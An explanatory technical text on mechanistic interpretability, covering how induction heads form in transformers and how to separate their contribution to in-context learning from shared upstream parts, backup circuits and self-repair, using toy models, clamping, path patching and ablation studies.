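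In a toy model, it is possible to list every component that forms. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning (2025)* describes a small transformer whose learning reduces to 19 quantities, three of which make up the induction head. When the researchers allowed only those three to change, the induction head formed in nearly the same way, and slightly faster. This showed that the induction head can form without changes in the other 16. Nobody can yet rule out every other component this way in a full language model.

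## Tracing shared upstream causes: previous-token heads and other common parts

A circuit's effects are especially hard to separate from those of components that form alongside it when they all depend on the same earlier component. An induction head usually gets its information about preceding tokens from a previous-token head, and other parts of the model can read the same information. If several mechanisms start to work once previous-token heads exist, in-context learning will improve at the same time as induction heads form, even if another mechanism produces most of the improvement.

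### One head that feeds two mechanisms

In the Harry Potter passage, the previous-token head's record that "Mrs" came before "Dursley" supports induction, but it also marks "Dursley" as a surname, so a different head could use it to find surnames wherever the text calls for one. Call this imaginary component the surname head. The wiring would be:

- previous-token head → induction head → in-context learning
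- previous-token head → surname head → in-context learning

Suppose the in-context learning score is 0.4 nats and falls to 0.1 when a researcher removes the previous-token head. The missing 0.3 nats could all come from the induction head, or most of it could come from the surname head. If the two contributions simply add up, these are the scores we would see:

| Intervention | Induction adds 0.3, surname head adds 0 | Induction adds 0.1, surname head adds 0.2 |
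|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Remove the previous-token head | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Block only its path to the induction head | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Block only its path to the surname head | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Removing the previous-token head harms both mechanisms, so the result is the same in both columns, whereas blocking one path gives different results. Removing the induction head would also work in this example, but real heads often have several functions, and blocking the path removes only those that depend on the previous-token head.

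Feucht and colleagues found that real models have concept heads that work in parallel with token heads. These concept heads could play the surname head's role, although they may not share previous-token heads with the token heads.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that removing eight previous-token heads from Pythia 1B lowered its accuracy on artificial induction sequences from 4.05% to zero, while removing matched random heads left it at 4.40%. In OLMo 1B, removing nine upstream heads lowered accuracy from 1.00% to zero, while the random control raised it to 2.20%. Accuracy fell in both models, as expected, but it started so low that the OLMo result is weak. The random control changed OLMo's accuracy by more than removing the upstream heads did. Removing the induction heads also brought accuracy close to zero, although in Pythia 1B the two sets had no heads in common. Removing either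 set would disable a circuit that depends on both, but neither ablation shows what else the upstream heads supply.

### Blocking a single path

To block one path, we need to know how the previous-token head's output enters the induction head. An attention head computes a query from the current position and a key from each earlier position, and it attends where the two match. It then brings over a third vector, the value, from those positions. In the standard induction circuit, the previous-token head affects the key.

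Path patching replaces the contribution that one component makes to another. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes a procedure that, applied to this case, has four steps:

1. Run the model on the original text and save every attention head's output.
2. Run it on a different text and save the previous-token head's output.
3. Run the original text again with this substitute output, holding all other heads at their saved values, and record the key that the induction head would compute.
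4. Run the original text once more, replacing only the induction head's key with the recorded one.

In the last run, the surname head still receives the previous-token head's real output. Step 3 recomputes the MLPs, so the procedure also blocks any influence that travels through MLPs between the two heads.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths and tested the textbook account of induction. They used a two-layer attention-only model with one previous-token head and two induction heads. As a baseline, they fed both induction heads an unrelated text, which changed the loss on each token by 0.702 nats on average, counting increases and decreases alike. Then they let the real text through only along chosen paths and calculated

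proportion explained = 1 − (average change in loss with only those paths intact) / 0.702.

| What the induction heads receive from the real text | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| Keys only through the previous-token head | 53% |
| Values only from the attended token itself | 64% |
| Queries only from the current token itself | 49% |
| All three restrictions together | 28% |

Each of the first three rows restricts one input and leaves the other two intact. Letting other first-layer heads pass on information about the same tokens raised the combined figure to 49%, but it raised the figure for keys to only 56%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues took this as a sign that the keys also use tokens further back than the previous one.

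This complicates the test for a shared cause. If a researcher blocks the path from the previous-token head and half of the in-context learning survives, that half could come from a surname head or from induction heads working with their remaining inputs. Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence in GPT-2 of induction heads that don't need a previous-token head. In these cases, an earlier head finds the last copy of the current token and passes its position to the induction head, which then attends to the next position. So the researcher should measure prefix matching again with the path blocked. The remaining in-context learning counts as evidence for another mechanism only if prefix matching has fallen to chance.

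The ablations that Olsson and colleagues plotted already address part of this problem. They set a head's output to zero but kept all later attention patterns from the intact model. Ablating an induction head this way removes only its contribution to later values and the output, so a surname head would still attend to the same positions. Under this ablation, in-context learning in attention-only models is nearly a sum of the heads' separate contributions. Almost all of it came from induction heads, so a second mechanism that shares the previous-token head can't account for much of the score in those models. In models with MLPs, the total is less close to a sum of separate contributions.

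Another way to separate two paths is to choose texts on which they favour different answers, since a text on which they agree would hide the difference. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) studies masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. One first-layer head attends to the token before the gap and another to the token after it, and both feed induction. When the earlier text supported answer A based on the token before the gap and answer B based on the token after it, removing the previous-token head shifted the prediction towards B, and removing the next-token head shifted it towards A.

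Because all these tests apply to a saved checkpoint, they leave open why the mechanisms formed when they did.

### Why parts that need each other appear together

A part of a network that is useless without another part gets almost no training signal until the other part begins to work. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, illustrated this with a toy model in which three vectors have to multiply together to give the right answer. The version below uses three single numbers, a, b and c. For the induction circuit, they could stand for the previous-token head, the matching operation and the copying operation. The loss is

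L = (1 − abc)² / 2,

so it reaches zero when the product is 1. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, each part changes at a rate equal to minus the slope of the loss:

da/dt = bc(1 − abc).

The equations for b and c have the same form. Because of the factor bc, a barely changes while b and c are small. If all three start at 0.1, they stay equal, and the equation becomes da/dt = a²(1 − a³). The time for a to reach 0.5 is the integral of 1/[a²(1 − a³)] from 0.1 to 0.5. Splitting the integrand into 1/a² + a/(1 − a³) gives 8 + 0.13, or about 8.1 time units.

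Now suppose an experimenter supplies some of the parts ready-made, fixing them at 1.

| Parts still free | Equation for a | Time for a to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | da/dt = a²(1 − a³) | about 8.1 |
| a and b | da/dt = a(1 − a²) | about 1.75 |
| a only | da/dt = 1 − a | ln(0.9/0.5), about 0.6 |

When all three parts are free, their product takes 5 time units to rise from 0.001 to 0.008. It reaches only 0.125 at time 8.1, but 0.9 by about time 10. The loss therefore stays on a long plateau and then drops abruptly, although nothing outside the circuit has changed. When only *a* is free, progress is fastest at the start and there is no plateau.

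The plateau comes from a saddle point at zero, where the loss is flat in every direction but isn't at a minimum. Raising all three parts from zero to a small value ε lowers the loss by only about ε³. With two parts, the reduction is about ε², so each additional part makes the plateau harder to leave.

The parts also form at nearly the same time if they start at different values. Multiplying the equation for a by 2a shows that a² grows at the rate 2abc(1 − abc). b² and c² grow at the same rate, so the difference between any two of the squares is constant. If a starts at 0.1 and b at 0.2, then b has reached only 0.92 when a reaches 0.9. We should expect parts of one circuit to have near-simultaneous onsets, and these don't reveal which part was delaying the others.

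We can add the shared-cause confound by giving a second mechanism, d, the use of part a. The loss becomes

L = (1 − abc)² / 2 + (1 − ad)² / 2.

When all four parts start at 0.1, a reaches 0.5 after about 1.7 time units in the numerical solution, and b and c reach it after about 3.3. The induction parts form in less than half the time they took alone, because the second mechanism trains the part they share. If the experimenter holds b and c at zero, a and d still reach 0.5 at about 1.75. So the second mechanism speeds up induction and barely depends on it, yet removing a from the finished model destroys both.

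### Clamping parts of the induction circuit during training

Singh and colleagues then tested a real network by clamping, or holding chosen activations at set values throughout training while the rest of the network learns. They trained two-layer attention-only transformers, with eight heads per layer, to label images of handwritten characters. Each prompt showed two labelled images from different classes, then a new image from one of those classes. There were 50 classes and five possible labels, which were reassigned in every prompt so that the model could find the answer only there.

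The model first learned to choose between the two labels it had been shown, which gave an accuracy of 50%. Accuracy stayed there until the induction heads formed, and then quickly rose to 99.99%.

Singh and colleagues divided the induction circuit into five steps:

1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token.
2. It copies that token's information into the current position.
3. A second-layer head reads its query, key and value from the right parts of the vectors at each position.
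4. It matches the query with the right key.
5. It copies the label it has found to the output.

They clamped different steps in a network with one active second-layer head.

| Supplied from the start | Loss while the rest is learned |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a phase change lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token attention (step 1) | Phase change of similar shape |
| Whole previous-token head (steps 1 and 2) | Much sharper phase change, about 75,000 iterations |
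| Copying (step 5 and the value part of step 3) | Small plateau, then a phase change of about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token head and copying | Closer to a smooth exponential fall |
| All of matching (steps 1, 2 and 4, and the query and key parts of step 3) | Smooth exponential fall |

From these results, they grouped the steps into three subcircuits: the previous-token head, matching within the induction head, and copying. Each could be learned fairly smoothly once the other two were in place, like a, b and c in the toy model. Earlier work had mostly treated copying as easy and looked for the cause of the phase change in the other two.

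Supplying previous-token attention from the start shifted the timing of the phase change only slightly. If the arrival of this attention had triggered everything else, the phase change should have come much earlier. Previous-token attention is therefore a poor candidate for the single common cause in this network, although the complete previous-token head clearly matters. The network had only one task, so the experiment can't show whether the same head would have helped a second mechanism.

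Singh and colleagues also inserted perfect matching into checkpoints from an ordinary run and measured the loss at each one. Copying still seemed to emerge in a phase change. But when they used clamping to supply perfect matching throughout training, copying improved smoothly from the start. The lack of matching had delayed copying in the ordinary run, so a sudden rise in a component's score doesn't mean that learning the component is itself abrupt.

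The details of a clamp can change the result. Singh and colleagues found that when they inserted a trained first layer and froze its weights, the second layer learned much faster if the inserted layer came from a run with the same initial weights, because different runs store the same information in different directions. Someone who transplanted a previous-token head from a run with different initial weights and saw little benefit might wrongly conclude that the head was unimportant. Forcing all eight first-layer heads to attend to the previous token severely slowed learning, probably because some of them normally help with copying.

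Ablations that block particular paths support that explanation. Singh and colleagues removed first-layer heads but kept the second layer's attention patterns from the intact model. In a second version, they kept the second layer's values instead and let its attention patterns change.

| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy with patterns kept | Accuracy with values kept |
|---|---|---|
| The three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
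| The other five heads | 34.27% | 99.32% |

The previous-token heads mainly affect where the second layer attends, and the other five mainly affect what it copies. An ordinary ablation of the whole first layer would have combined the two effects. Several previous-token heads also fed several induction heads, with enough redundancy that removing single heads was often misleading.

Adding classes to the data slowed the matching subcircuit but not the copying one, and adding labels slowed copying but not matching. Both changes delayed the phase change. When Singh and colleagues clamped only the previous-token head and let matching and copying develop together, each change still caused a delay, so they could no longer tell which subcircuit was responsible. The main clamping results held across five sets of initial weights, though with some sets the model learned 15 labels as quickly as 10.

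Changing the vocabulary size could similarly help separate mechanisms in a language model. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary may delay induction heads by making copying harder. If so, a mechanism that uses the previous-token head without copying tokens should be delayed less, unless the head they share develops only as part of learning induction. Vocabulary size also changes how much text each token covers, so researchers would have to compare the models at matching points in the text.

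### When two strategies share the later heads

Mechanisms can share later components too. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, changed the image task so that each class kept the same label throughout training. The model could now succeed either by copying the label of the matching example in the prompt, or by remembering which label belonged to the new item's class and selecting that label from the prompt. To tell which strategy dominated, the researchers swapped the two labels in the prompt so that copying and memory gave opposite answers.

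The copying strategy dominated early in training. Copying and memory were both present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, and the memory strategy then dominated. The second-layer heads hardly changed during the switch. The first-layer heads stopped attending to the previous token and attended to their own position instead, which made the second-layer heads part of the memory strategy rather than an induction circuit.

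To confirm this, Singh and colleagues put the final second-layer weights into earlier checkpoints. After the initial plateau, the hybrid models behaved almost exactly like the originals. In the reverse test, fixing the first layer as it was at a given checkpoint stopped the later change in strategy.

They also found that copying could emerge quickly only while the memory strategy was slowly developing, because that helped train the second-layer heads the two strategies shared. This is the pattern in the four-part toy model, where mechanism d speeds up induction by training part a. An observer of the ordinary run would see the second-layer heads and in-context learning appear together and could reasonably credit the induction circuit. The circuit did carry out the copying, but its timing depended on the competing memory strategy, which the in-context learning score doesn't measure.

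### A toy model with no outside help

In the small transformer of *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, by contrast, the induction head needs no help from other mechanisms. Muşat and colleagues gave the model N labelled items and asked for the label of one of them. Of the 19 quantities that they proved training can change, the three that make up the induction head correspond closely to the three subcircuits that Singh and colleagues identified:

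- attention from each label to the item just before it
- matching between the queried item and the item retrieved at each label
- output of the label that the match selects

The head still formed when only these three were free to change, which rules out any explanation in which it needs one of the other 16 to get started. In the four-part model above, the same test would not reproduce the normal timing, because fixing d at zero would delay b and c from 3.3 to 8.1.

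The closure doesn't separate the previous-token head from the rest of the circuit, since attention to the preceding item is one of the three quantities. It also doesn't show how much a second mechanism might gain from that attention, because a second mechanism would be of no use in this task.

Muşat and colleagues also proved the order in which the three quantities emerge, in a simplified case where only those quantities are free to vary. Output reaches half strength first, after a time proportional to N when N is large. Matching follows, after a time proportional to N². Attention to the preceding item also takes time proportional to N² but forms last, even though it acts first when the model reads a prompt.

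This happens because an untrained attention layer averages over all the preceding tokens. The average includes a little of the correct label, which is enough for the output to begin learning. Each label's position also contains a little information about its item, which lets matching develop. Only then is there strong training pressure to sharpen the first layer's attention. So a rise in previous-token attention after matching has started is not evidence that the two belong to different circuits. Trott's Pythia checkpoints were too far apart to show whether language models follow the same order.

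The result doesn't by itself transfer to large language models, because they don't meet the proof's conditions. In the proof, all weights start at zero, each update uses the whole data distribution, and the items and labels have no preferred directions. The model has no MLPs, and each layer's output goes into its own slot, whereas an ordinary transformer adds all outputs into one shared vector, where they can interfere. Most importantly, a language model learns many tasks at once, and any of them could help train its previous-token heads. The theorem about timing also defines the emergence of in-context learning as the moment when all three quantities pass one half, so it isn't independent evidence that circuit and capability emerge at the same time, although in the experiments the loss did fall as the three quantities grew.

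To test whether a suspected circuit depends on learning elsewhere in a language model, a researcher could train only that circuit and keep everything else at its initial values. If the circuit failed to form, it would need some outside support, though this might be as basic as usable token representations. If it formed at the usual time, that would be good evidence that it doesn't need learning elsewhere, but another mechanism could still produce part of the capability in the ordinary run.

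### The smeared-key experiment

Olsson and colleagues supplied previous-token information directly, by changing the architecture. In their smeared-key models, every attention head mixes the key at position j with the key at the position before it:

new kⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁.

Each head learns its own α, and σ converts it into a number between 0 and 1. When σ(α) = 1, the head works normally. When σ(α) = 0, the key at the position of "Dursley" is the key for "Mrs", so a head that matches identical tokens will attend from the second "Mrs" to "Dursley". One head can then perform induction without a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

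They predicted that a one-layer model with this change would go through the phase change, and that deeper models might do so earlier than usual. If induction heads were only one of several major contributors, part of the rise in in-context learning should come early and the rest at the usual time. The one-layer model went through the phase change, the two-layer model did so earlier than usual, and the rise in in-context learning moved with it.

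The one-layer result is strong evidence against one suspected common cause, the network learning to compose its layers. In a one-layer model, no head can use another head's output, but in-context learning still rose. So the rise doesn't require composition between attention heads once a head can match on the previous token. Data order can't explain the difference from the ordinary models, which saw the same text in the same order.

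The experiment doesn't rule out a shared upstream cause, because the change gives all heads access to the previous token. A surname head could use the smeared key to find words that follow "Mrs" or "Mr", so it too could form in a one-layer model, and earlier in a two-layer model. If the surname head produced much of the in-context learning, that part of the score would also have moved earlier. The experiment shows that access to the previous token affects the timing, but it can't show how much each mechanism that uses this access contributed.

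The smearing result narrows the list of rival explanations. Smearing changes only the keys, which help determine where a head attends. It does not directly help a mechanism that needs the previous token in its values, or in an MLP at the same position. If such a mechanism had produced a large part of the rise in the two-layer model, we would expect that part to have still occurred near its usual time. Olsson and colleagues describe the shift as matching precisely, which counts against a large delayed part, though a small one could be hard to see in the curves.

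Smearing keys made the phase change happen earlier, but its timing hardly changed when Singh and colleagues fixed previous-token attention. Smearing supplies more of the circuit because it puts the previous token's information into the key, where the matching operation uses it. With only the attention fixed, the network still has to copy that information and learn to read it in the next layer. The models and tasks also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

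Olsson and colleagues rated this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones, where the change makes less difference. They concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large increase in in-context learning, but that other mechanisms may contribute in larger models. The experiment also doesn't rule out that the mechanism changes later in training. Their technical notes list only one- and two-layer smeared-key models, so any conclusion about deeper models is an extrapolation.

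A small addition to the experiment would test whether separate paths contribute to in-context learning. In a smeared-key model, one number, σ(α), controls each head's direct access to the previous token's key. At a checkpoint just after the rise, a researcher could remove that access by setting σ(α) to 1, first only in the heads that pass the induction test and then only in the others. The one-layer model has no earlier head to supply the information by another route. If in-context learning fell only when the induction heads lost access, the surname head and similar alternatives would account for little of it. If it fell in both tests, several mechanisms would be using the same information. A single head could still combine copying with another mechanism, so the researcher would also need to measure the loss separately on tokens that copying can predict and on those it can't.

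## Testing for redundant and backup circuits

Removing a head or blocking a path shows what a model loses at one checkpoint, but the loss can be small because another part of the model performs the same function. A researcher may then dismiss a circuit that contributes much of the capability in the intact model. The opposite mistake is to credit a circuit with the capability because it can produce it, when another circuit could have produced the capability without the first.

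Both mistakes come from redundancy, which can take several forms:

- Parallel copies all work at the same time in the intact model.
- A backup circuit does little until another component is damaged, and then does some or all of that component's work.
- In a handover, one mechanism produces the capability early in training and a different one replaces it later.

### Two heads that each nearly suffice

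Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and each of two heads adds 4 to the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) of the correct one. With neither head, the log-odds are zero and accuracy is 50%. With one head, the odds are about 55 to 1 and accuracy is 98.2%. With both, the odds are about 3,000 to 1 and accuracy is 99.97%.

Removing one head lowers accuracy by less than 2 points, which suggests that it hardly matters, but keeping only that head gives 98.2% accuracy, which shows that it is nearly sufficient. These results are consistent because accuracy can't rise much above 98%. On the log-odds scale, each head adds 4 whether or not the other is present.

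Singh and colleagues found much the same pattern in their image-labelling network, which has eight heads in its second layer. Removing the strongest induction head, Head 3, lowered accuracy by about 1 point, and removing any other single head made almost no difference. When they switched off every second-layer head except Head 3, accuracy was still about 98%. Other heads also did well on their own, and the heads with the strongest induction attention generally did best.

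Head 3 alone reached 98% accuracy, and the other seven heads together reached 99%. If their log-odds add, the full network should reach 99.98%, close to the 99.99% it actually reached. This fits parallel copies, though the check is rough because accuracy averages over many prompts. Heads in the same layer don't receive each other's output, so the other seven couldn't have responded to the loss of Head 3.

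Singh and colleagues then trained the network from the same initial weights with only one second-layer head active throughout each run. Each of the eight heads learned the task on its own, usually later than the full network did. Head 3 learned it fastest and was also the first to emerge in the full network. But Head 1, which emerged second in the full network, was the third slowest alone.

The capability therefore didn't need Head 3 or any other particular second-layer head, though it may still have needed some head that performs induction. Anyone who claims a circuit was necessary should say whether they mean the specific heads in that circuit or any heads that carry out the same computation.

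### What each kind of ablation can show

A single ablation removes one component, and a joint ablation removes several at once. A keep-only ablation keeps one component and removes all the alternatives to it. In a frozen ablation, the researcher removes a component but holds chosen later components at the outputs they had in the intact model, so that they can't compensate.

The results differ between the two-head model and another invented one, in which head A adds 8 to the log-odds and a later head B adds nothing. If A is removed, B adds 6. The table gives the log-odds of the correct answer.

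| Test | Parallel copies | Main head A with backup B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 8 | 8 |
| Remove A (keep only B) | 4 | 6 |
| Remove B (keep only A) | 4 | 8 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 |
| Remove A, with B frozen | 4 | 0 |

With parallel copies, removing either one lowers the score by 4 and removing both lowers it by 8, the sum of the single effects. With a backup, the single removals lower the score by 2 and 0, far less in total than the 8 from removing both circuits. This comparison works only on a scale where independent contributions add. Even with parallel copies, accuracy would fall by less than 2 points if either were removed and by 50 if both were.

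Freezing B while ablating A shows whether B is a parallel copy or a backup. Freezing does not change the result if B is a parallel copy, but it stops a backup from compensating for the loss of A. The frozen test measures what A contributes in normal operation, whereas an ordinary ablation measures how well the model performs without A. These results can be very different, and the first is the one needed to study what produced a capability.

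Keep-only tests are easiest to interpret when the capability survives. If it disappears, the kept circuit may be inadequate, or the researcher may have removed something that every circuit needs. Frozen tests have a related weakness, because they combine signals from an intact model and a damaged one that would not normally occur together.

### The ablations by Olsson and colleagues

Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time from their small models, at 200 checkpoints per model, and measured the loss on 10,000 texts. They found that induction heads supplied almost all the in-context learning in attention-only models from the start of the phase change to the end of training.

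Backups are unlikely to have distorted this result much. The induction heads in these models were in the last layer, so no later head could respond to their removal. Keeping the attention patterns from the intact model also stopped later heads from attending elsewhere when an earlier head was removed. Parallel copies could have made each induction head look less important, but that would have weakened the finding rather than produced it.

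Removing most of the other heads raised the in-context learning score. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the model can predict some tokens from either what it learned in training or the earlier text. If an ablation damages its ability to use what it learned in training, the model gains more from the earlier text, so the score can rise while the model gets worse. Researchers should therefore report the losses at tokens 50 and 500 separately, along with the score.

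For models with MLPs, Olsson and colleagues considered the ablations only suggestive evidence that induction heads are the primary mechanism. They describe several ways in which the ablations could mislead:

- Removing a head may shift an MLP's inputs enough to break its neurons, even if the head played no meaningful part. This would exaggerate the head's importance.
- An MLP may use two heads but work reasonably well with either, so removing them one at a time would understate their importance.
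- Before the output, the model rescales its vector to a standard size (layer normalisation). If one of two similar heads is missing, the rescaling can enlarge the other's contribution and hide the loss.

The measured contribution can be too high or too low, so we can't treat it as a minimum or a maximum. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head had the opposite effect on the score from removing the others, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

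They did no ablations on their large models, partly because of the compute required. The number of heads grows roughly with the cube root of model size, and the compute for each test grows in proportion to model size, so testing every head in a model 1,000 times larger takes about 10,000 times as much compute. Removing a group of heads at once takes far less compute than testing each head separately.

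*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a joint ablation of this kind on artificial token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters performed at chance, while removing the same number of other heads hurt performance only a little. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance. Its remaining performance could come from another mechanism or from induction heads that the researchers' score missed.

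Joint ablation doesn't rule out backups outside the ablated group. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads from larger models, few-shot accuracy barely fell. Those heads may have contributed little, or later heads may have compensated. Repeating the test with the later heads frozen would help distinguish these explanations.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues documented backup heads in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone. Three "name-mover" heads help write the correct name, Mary, to the output. When the researchers removed these heads, other heads took over much of this function.

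In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works. Removing the three name-movers lowered the log-odds of the correct name over the other name by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also froze the backups at their normal outputs, the log-odds fell by a further 0.57. The name-movers therefore seemed to contribute 0.85 with the backups frozen, compared with 0.28 in the ordinary test.

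Removing the name-movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The comparison uses log-odds, so the ceiling on accuracy can't explain the extra damage.

McGrath and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation between whole layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B and named it the Hydra effect, though researchers now usually call it self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024) traced part of it to layer normalisation and part to a small number of MLP neurons that normally counteract an earlier head's output, but do so less when that head is removed. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

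Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that conclusion. They argue that the compensating parts respond to the removed signal at a fixed rate already present in the intact model, rather than switching on after damage. They tested this on four models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict, and the researchers changed the signal in those neurons gradually instead of deleting it.

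The contributions of the later components changed almost linearly as the signal weakened, whereas a backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal falls below some level. Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a reliable slope. Fifty-two of these were "counterweights", which contributed more as the signal weakened, and 16 contributed less. Layer normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that the researchers checked.

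Ahmad and colleagues also tested the GPT-2 circuit for names. Seven of the ten heads they could reach followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. But their main evidence comes from a single true-or-false task, so it doesn't show that all self-repair works this way. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes more than one kind of response in Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text, backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress copying gradually stopped doing so.

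This dispute affects how we interpret a capability that survives ablation. Unlike a spare copy of the circuit, a counterweight may work against the circuit in the intact model. In either case, a model's performance after ablation is a poor guide to how much its other circuits contributed before.

Redundancy in the text can have a similar effect within a single head. If "Mrs Dursley" has appeared twice, an induction head may split its attention between the two copies. Because its attention weights must add up to 1, blocking one copy shifts attention to the other. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) reports self-repair between attention scores in several models, and compares the effect of removing several scores at once to the sum of the effects of removing each separately.

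### Searching for an unknown backup

A perfectly dormant backup has no effect on the intact model, so removing it there tells us nothing. Gong and colleagues therefore measured how much the effect of removing each head grows once the main circuit is gone:

growth = effect of removing the head without the main circuit − effect of removing it with the main circuit present.

They ranked the heads by this growth. A randomly chosen known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. To check whether general damage explained this result, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 whose removal did the most similar damage at a similar depth. When they removed those sets instead, known backups ranked above other heads only 40% of the time, no better than chance.

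The evidence beyond GPT-2's name circuit is weaker. Growth agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. For induction circuits in eight other models, the heads this method selected improved the circuit more than random heads did. But in three of them, adding the next-strongest induction heads worked at least as well.

A researcher can also delete the known circuit and repeat the original search. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this test on circuits that distinguish living from non-living things. The search found no strong, compact replacement, but it could have missed a backup spread thinly across many connections.

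Two different circuits can implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that changing the inputs can lead a search to select different components that perform the same function interchangeably. If a second circuit also performs induction, that counts against the claim that the particular heads in the first were necessary, but induction itself may still have been.

### Choosing what replaces the removed output

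Researchers usually ablate a component by setting its output to zero, replacing it with its average, or substituting its output from another text. These methods can give different results. Suppose a neuron has the value 5 for true statements and 3 for false ones. Setting it to zero pushes it well past its usual value for false statements instead of removing the signal. Setting it to an average of 4 would be neutral.

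Ahmad and colleagues found that all three methods change the signal by an amount that the researcher doesn't control and that varies between prompts. An average is neutral overall only if it is computed from balanced texts, and even then it can be far from neutral for a particular pair of statements. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that zeroing neurons and replacing their values with those from other texts led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons.

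Researchers should therefore repeat important ablations, replacing the component's output in at least two ways. If a result appears only when the output is set to zero, the unusual input to later layers may have caused it. Yin and Steinhardt found that their conclusions held with methods other than averaging.

### Comparing the damage with controls

*Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) removed the top induction head from small public models and measured how well they completed repeated sequences. As controls, it compared the damage with the effects of removing each of 24 random heads and of removing the whole MLP in the same layer.

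| Model | Damage compared with random heads |
|---|---|
| OPT-125m | 9.6 standard deviations above their average |
| Pythia-160m | 4.3 standard deviations above |
| Pythia-410m | 2.1 standard deviations above |
| GPT-2 models | Weak or not significant |

The first three results all have p = 0.04, although the effect sizes vary greatly. With 24 random heads, the smallest possible p-value is 1/25, and it means only that the induction head did more damage than any of them. Pythia-160m has 144 heads, so comparing the induction head with all the others could give a p-value as low as 1/144, or about 0.007.

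In Pythia-70m, removing the top induction head lowered the copying score by 1.41, but removing the MLP as a control lowered it by 2.16. A large drop after removing the head is therefore not enough to credit the head with the whole capability. The MLP's larger effect doesn't show that it does the copying, because an MLP is a much bigger component than a single head and later layers may depend on it for many purposes. Saldaña Ulloa concluded only that induction circuits contribute causally.

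A test on an unrelated ability can rule out general damage. Saldaña Ulloa measured how much better Pythia-160m predicts real words than impossible letter strings. The gap was 4.32 bits per byte before the top induction head was removed and 4.36 after, so the removal affected copying but not this ability.

The weak result in GPT-2 is ambiguous because the study removed only one induction head. Other induction heads may have kept copying, or later heads may have compensated. Removing the induction heads together and then repeating the test with later heads frozen would test for both possibilities.

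The random heads should come from the same layers, as in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025), so that a difference in depth can't explain a difference in damage. The control group also shouldn't contain many weaker induction heads, because they would make the main result look less specific. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) describes excluding the 300 heads with the highest induction scores from its random controls.

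The harm from removing a circuit can also vary with position in the text. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that the harm from removing function-vector heads largely levelled off after the early part of a text, while the harm from removing induction heads kept growing. A single score can hide this difference, but plotting the loss at every position would show it.

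### Repeating the ablation through the onset

Ablating parts of the finished model can miss the circuit that first produced the capability, because another circuit may have taken over by then. In this invented example of such a handover, the last column gives the in-context learning score after the researcher removes all the induction heads present at each checkpoint.

| Training tokens (billions) | Intact score (nats) | Score without induction heads (nats) |
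|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The induction heads account for the whole 0.30-nat rise, but by 200 billion tokens, removing them has an effect of only 0.02 nats. Someone who tested only the final checkpoint would wrongly conclude that they never mattered. If another mechanism had produced the rise and induction heads had replaced it later, the same test would wrongly suggest that induction heads had produced the rise.

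Singh and colleagues found that first-layer heads in their network helped lower the loss early in training through a direct connection to the output. By the end of training, cutting that connection lowered accuracy by only 0.01 points, because the second-layer induction heads had taken over this small role.

The last two rows of the table could also come from a backup that grew stronger while induction heads continued to perform the task. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair for one of GPT-2's name-mover heads increased as researchers trained the model further on the name task. Freezing later components would distinguish the two explanations if the backup lies in a later layer. If the score at 200 billion tokens falls from 0.38 to 0.10, the induction heads still perform the task and a backup compensates when they are removed. If it stays at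 0.38, another mechanism has replaced them.

Because heads can change roles, both the list of induction heads and any averages used as replacements need to come from the checkpoint being tested. Testing a checkpoint just before the onset provides another control. If removing the heads that later become induction heads lowers the capability score at that checkpoint, they were doing something useful before they performed induction.

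Even if removing the circuit eliminates the whole gain at every checkpoint through the onset, this shows only that the model was using the circuit at those times. Barez and colleagues noted the same limit for finished models. The other weights had developed alongside the circuit before it was removed, and once the circuit had lowered the loss, there was less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing another way.

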